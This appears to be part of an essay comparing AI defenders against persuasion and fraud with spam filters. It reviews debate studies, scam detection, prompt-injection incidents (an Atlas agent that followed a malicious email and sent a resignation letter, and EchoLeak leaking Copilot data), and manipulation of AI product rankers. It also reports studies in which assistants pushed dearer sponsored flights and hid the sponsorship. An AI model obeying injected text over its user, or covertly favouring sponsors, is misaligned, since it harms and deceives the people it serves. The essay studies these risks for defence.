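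People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When people could question a single AI that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change. That AI defended the wrong answer as often as the right one, and people couldn't reliably tell from the arguments which it was doing. The result therefore doesn't mean that an honest adviser is useless.

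Debate is promising, but 57.6% accuracy is not very far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people read a debate and then took a weighted vote. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate more helpful than a single adviser for judging claims about COVID-19. Debate less often led people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

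Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI doesn't work reliably. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop may be due to chance. A weak model on someone's phone might therefore be a poor judge between two strong ones.

Both sides in these debates also had the same number of turns and words. Outside the laboratory, a persuader could make dozens of claims while the defender answered only a few, and making many claims seems to be a large part of why AI is persuasive.

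### Scam calls and texts

Phone fraud is a more promising target for a detector than political persuasion, because the scammer eventually has to ask for money, a password or access to a device. The need for such a detector is also growing. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites a 260% rise in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, and concludes that AI has so far helped attackers more than defenders. Pritom and colleagues found that commercial tools for stopping scam texts weren't robust, which supports that conclusion.

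The rarity of scams is less of an obstacle to detecting them than it seems. Suppose a person gets five calls a day and one call in 1,000 is a scam. Over 200 days, a detector that catches 99% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other calls will almost certainly catch the one scam and raise about ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven is right, but the person gets a false alarm only about once every 20 days.

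Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. Hanging up and calling the bank on the number printed on the card takes a few minutes, and does no harm if the call really was from the bank. If the phone cut off calls automatically, those ten mistakes might include cutting off a hospital or a frightened relative. People may also start to ignore a warning that is usually wrong, so a phone could use its most intrusive alarm only when the caller asks for a payment.

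### Which kind of defender does the evidence favour?

A defender could block messages, label them, summarise them, answer back or check their sources.

| Form | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person never sees a good argument | Decades of success with spam, where most people agree on what to block |
| Labelling | Needless distrust | Less belief change in DISARM and fewer bad choices in AI Watchdog, but no clear effect from "Sponsored" labels |
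| Summarising | The summary omits or distorts the best point | Volkova and colleagues tested rewritten text, but not its effect on readers |
| Answering back | The defender talks the person out of a true belief | Moderate gains in accuracy from debate |
| Checking sources | People adopt the checker's mistakes | Better judgements of headlines in two recent studies |

The evidence best supports warning people when they are making a decision, and offering a source check or an opposing argument to anyone who wants to know more. All of these leave the original message visible, so people can still overrule the system when it is wrong. Blocking makes sense mainly for known bad senders and links, which email filters already block.

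If an AI persuades partly by making 37 claims in a conversation, a defender that summarised only the three strongest would take away much of its advantage and save the reader time, though these experiments didn't test this. But the defender would then decide which arguments matter. Volkova and colleagues instructed their system's rewriting component to correct faulty reasoning and keep all the information. They used software to score the emotions, moral language and other features of the rewritten text, but those scores can't show whether the text made any reader harder to fool.

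Answering back can also work without a private assistant. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tested a bot that wrote personalised replies. The bot moved people's ratings 0.35 points toward the truth on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 in a control group. Its designers had chosen the truth as its goal, and a bot with another goal could presumably use the same personal details just as well.

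### Does the help weaken people's own judgement?

Email users stopped checking their junk folders as spam filters improved. Losing the habit of judging arguments would be more serious, because people also have to judge them when no machine is there to help.

Rani and colleagues tested 67 people three times over four weeks. In each session, people judged some news items alone, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. By week 4, their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower than in the first session. They had become worse at spotting fakes, while their judgements of real news hadn't changed.

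Accuracy fell this sharply only right after people had used the AI. At the start of each session, before they used it, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to have largely recovered between sessions, and tiredness or short-term reliance on the AI may explain the bigger drop. Rani and colleagues also describe no comparison group that took the same tests without AI, so some of the decline could be boredom with the task. The study is better evidence that people learned no lasting skill than that they lost one.

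Trust in AI may matter more than how often people use it. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have seen more of AI's mistakes, but the correlation could also reflect other differences between the groups.

How the defender talks to people may also matter. Rani and colleagues found that people whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own at the start of a session (a correlation of 0.46), while people whose AI gave away the answer immediately tended to be worse (−0.31). This may be because people who were already good at spotting fakes had different conversations with the AI. People also tended to be slightly less accurate while the AI was helping them if it asked guiding questions, so a defender that tries to teach may protect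 people a little less while they learn.

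## Can the defender be deceived, or serve someone else?

A spam filter can only sort mail. If a spammer fools it, a message reaches the inbox, and the reader can still delete it. An AI assistant that reads someone's mail may also be able to send messages, edit files or pay bills, so whoever fools the assistant may be able to use those powers against its user. The company that runs the assistant can direct it without fooling it, and may earn money by having it steer users toward products they wouldn't otherwise choose.

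### Mail that gives orders

Prompt injection means placing text in a message or web page so that an AI system reading it follows the text instead of its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's tests of Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send mail. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. If a spam filter had misjudged the same email, the only result would have been a strange message in the user's inbox.

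Security researchers found a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an email could make Copilot send confidential information to an outsider without the user clicking on anything, even though Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect such attacks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists similar data leaks involving Google's Gemini Enterprise in December 2025 and ChatGPT in January 2026.

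*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the problem to how language models work. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, a database treats an outsider's text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it processes its instructions and the user's mail as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The NCSC therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely preventable. The Record quotes the warning's author as writing that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance", so organisations have to manage it through careful design, which may include limiting the systems' uses.

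OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that people can learn to recognise scams, whereas only the developer can fix the agent, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. OpenAI does advise users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks and check its requests for confirmation. This is sensible advice, but people save less time by delegating if they have to check every important step.

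A defender against persuasion can avoid much of this danger because it doesn't need to send mail or spend money. If the defender can only attach warnings, an attacker who fools it gains about as much as a spammer who fools a filter. The attacker may gain a little more if the defender wrongly tells the user that a fraudulent message is safe.

### How much do the defences help?

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent, rewarding the model when an attack worked, so that it could find weaknesses before outsiders did. The model found strategies that human testers had missed, and some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these attacks and gave all Atlas users the new version. The announcement doesn't give the attacks' success rates before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent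 became.

Even a very good defence could leave a serious problem. Suppose it stops 99.9% of emails containing injected instructions, the share of spam that Google says Gmail blocks. If a million people's assistants each receive one such email, 1,000 of them will still follow the instructions. Storm's pharmacy spam, by contrast, earned money only when a person decided to buy.

### Persuading a machine that ranks products

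Text can also influence an AI system without giving it instructions. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers who add persuasive text to a listing so that an AI system will rank it higher for shoppers. In one test, an engine hose rose from tenth place to first after its listing gained a made-up review that praised it and disparaged its rivals.

Their defence, SCI-Defense, has a language model score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. In practice, it flags a listing when the highest of the five scores reaches 0.8. It moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so that the seller can appeal. Senders can't appeal when Gmail puts their mail in the spam folder.

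Yu and colleagues tested it on 1,152 manipulated texts. Half were step-by-step arguments for a product or web page, and half were invented reviews. They also tried a much simpler check that flags any text longer than 3,437 characters.

| | SCI-Defense | Length check |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arguments caught | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Invented reviews caught | 96.2% | 80.2% |
| Honest texts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 1.1% |

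SCI-Defense reduced the share of manipulated items that reached the top three from 57% to 6.7%. This is lower than the 17% that would have ranked there without manipulation, because the defence demotes a flagged item even if the item deserved its place.

The length check did almost as well because the manipulated texts were typically more than three times as long as the honest ones. A seller could evade it by writing less, and when Yu and colleagues shortened the manipulated texts to the length of the honest ones, the check did no better than chance. But the shorter texts got their item into the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, compared with 51% at full length. SCI-Defense, at its normal setting, reduced that only to between 15% and 19%. A length limit may therefore be useful even when sellers comply with it. An AI persuader likewise became less effective when researchers held it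 to a human debater's length and speed.

On web pages, SCI-Defense caught only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the invented reviews, compared with 98% and 100% on Amazon listings. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because arguments for informational pages sound less like sales pitches. The web test covered only 96 searches, but political and medical questions are probably closer to those searches than to shopping. SCI-Defense also caught fewer than 3% of listings that a language model had rewritten to include made-up statistics, because it doesn't check whether claims are true. However, few of those rewrites improved a listing's rank.

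SCI-Defense would also wrongly demote an honest seller in about one search in eight, since each ranking has ten listings and the false-alarm rate is 1.2%.

### When attacker and defender use the same model

In most of these tests, one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the manipulative texts, ranked the listings and judged them for manipulation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may more easily recognise attacks written by a model from its own family. When they used the larger GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed with the smaller model on 98.9% of the texts. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of judge, but it does not show how well the defence would work against texts from another company's model.

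A shared model may help an attacker more than the defender. If the defender uses a model that anyone can download, an attacker can test thousands of messages on a private copy and send only the ones that work, as spammers could with SpamAssassin. When hundreds of millions of people rely on the same assistant, a message that fools it for one user may well fool it for many others. Lowd and Meek's word lists were valuable to spammers for the same reason.

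A provider that keeps its model private has some advantages. OpenAI's automated attacker could use the agent's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't see, to diagnose failed attacks. A provider can also learn from attacks on any of its users and update the model for all of them. But better models will make attackers more capable too, so progress in AI doesn't by itself favour the defender.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes a dilemma in putting a separate guard model in front of the assistant to protect it. A guard weaker than the assistant misses attacks that only the stronger model can understand, while an equally capable guard makes every request slower and more expensive. At TREC, combining spam filters that made different mistakes worked better than any single filter, so a guard from a different developer might add more protection than a second copy of the same model.

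### Advertising in the assistant

An email provider earns nothing from spammers, who use up its computing power and annoy its customers, so its interests roughly match its users'. An AI company has a similar interest in stopping outside attackers. It also has a financial reason to stop sellers from tricking its assistant into recommending their products, since it could charge them for those recommendations. But if a seller does pay the company for recommendations, the company's interests may differ from its users'.

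OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American ChatGPT users in February 2026. By 31 August the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the number in late August as 20,000.

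OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see conversations and that it doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's design fits the first promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate system reads the conversation and selects the advertisements. *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out that leaving the answer unchanged keeps the advertising apart from the information people use to decide. Other companies separate advertisements from answers differently. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that in some markets Google's advertisements can appear within its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.

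Critics doubt that such promises will last. Reece (2026) thinks that a company making money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. When OpenAI started selling advertisements by the click, Battelle (2026) argued in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that advertisers could now compare their returns with those from Google or Meta, and that OpenAI would have to change its product if it fell behind. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rules about which advertisements it accepts changed four times between March and August, and that they now allow some for health and finance. But these changes don't show that OpenAI has broken its promise about answers.

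The temptation could be large. Advertising at the August rate brings in less than a dollar a year for each of more than a billion weekly users, while a 10% commission on one $1,350 flight is $135.

### Do assistants favour sponsors when asked to?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsored airlines but didn't require it. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the only alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time.

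In a second test, the customer had already asked to book a flight that wasn't sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues didn't find any false statements about the flights, so a fact-checker wouldn't have caught this.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored flight |
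|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently. The table still shows why one test isn't enough, since Claude favoured sponsors least often but was the worst at disclosing them. Good instructions didn't always help either. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, both generally recommended the sponsored flight more often than before.

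*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1.0% and zero.

That defence is very easy to use, but it only helps people who suspect a problem and know what to compare. In another test, Maier and colleagues instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned such loans or lenders in all 200 replies. That count includes any mention, even a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested this made very little difference.

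In all these tests the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves. The results therefore show that a company could make many models secretly favour advertisers with a few sentences of instructions, which users normally can't see. They don't show that ChatGPT or any other consumer assistant does this.

### Why a provider might still protect its users

People can leave an assistant they don't trust, and in Velez and colleagues' experiment a covertly persuasive chatbot made users somewhat less willing to keep using it. OpenAI also sells subscriptions, which depend on people finding the answers useful. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that free users can avoid advertisements by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. As with spam in 2008, the people with the least protection may be those who don't choose or can't afford something better.

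Reputation and competition work best against steering that users notice. A traveller who sees only the expensive flight has no reason to complain if she doesn't know there was a cheaper one. The law can deal with some hidden steering, because American regulators consider it deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payment determines the order. The same law could apply if OpenAI promised independent answers and then let advertisers influence them. The law is less useful against an assistant that openly discloses a sponsor and still recommends a bad product.

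### Remedies and what each would fix

| Remedy | Against outside attackers | Against the provider's own interests |
|---|---|---|
| A defender from a separate supplier | Helps if the two models make different mistakes | Helps if the supplier doesn't depend on the same advertisers |
| A defender on the user's device | Keeps private data local, but a small model may miss more | The assistant's provider can't quietly change its instructions |
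| A legal duty of loyalty | Only indirectly, by making carelessness expensive | Covers disclosed steering as well as hidden steering |
| Outside audits | Can find weaknesses before attackers do | Can find a consistent slant, but may miss one aimed at a few people |

The most practical remedy for biased recommendations is probably to have a second assistant, from a separate supplier that earns no commission, compare the flights. That supplier has to be truly independent, because two products with different names may use the same underlying model or earn commissions from the same airlines.

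Running the defender on a phone or laptop gives the user more control over it. But small models tend to be weaker, and a defender that shares nothing can't learn from other people's reports. Users would still have to trust whoever supplied the software and its updates.

A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. This would go further than disclosure, because labeling the expensive flight in the flight experiments as sponsored doesn't make it a good choice. But someone would have to prove that the provider had broken the duty. A single bad recommendation could be an honest mistake, so courts would need evidence from many conversations.

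Outside audits could supply that evidence, if auditors test what users see. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers to questions about products from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They also put the questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini models through the interfaces for software developers, which are easier to test automatically. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT had only 12.0% of their cited websites in common, and the two versions of Gemini 14.8%. An auditor who tested only the developer version could easily miss a slant in the public one. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so an auditor needs many answers to tell a slant from chance.

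Small technical mistakes can also ruin an audit. On their first attempt, Maier and colleagues allowed the AI judge too little text for its verdicts, and the models appeared to recommend the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, instead of the roughly 65% expected from the original study. Another mistake made it look as if the models hid sponsorships in 3% of cases instead of about 96%. An AI company could have published either figure in good faith as proof that its assistant was honest. Maier and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact software they used so that others can find such errors.
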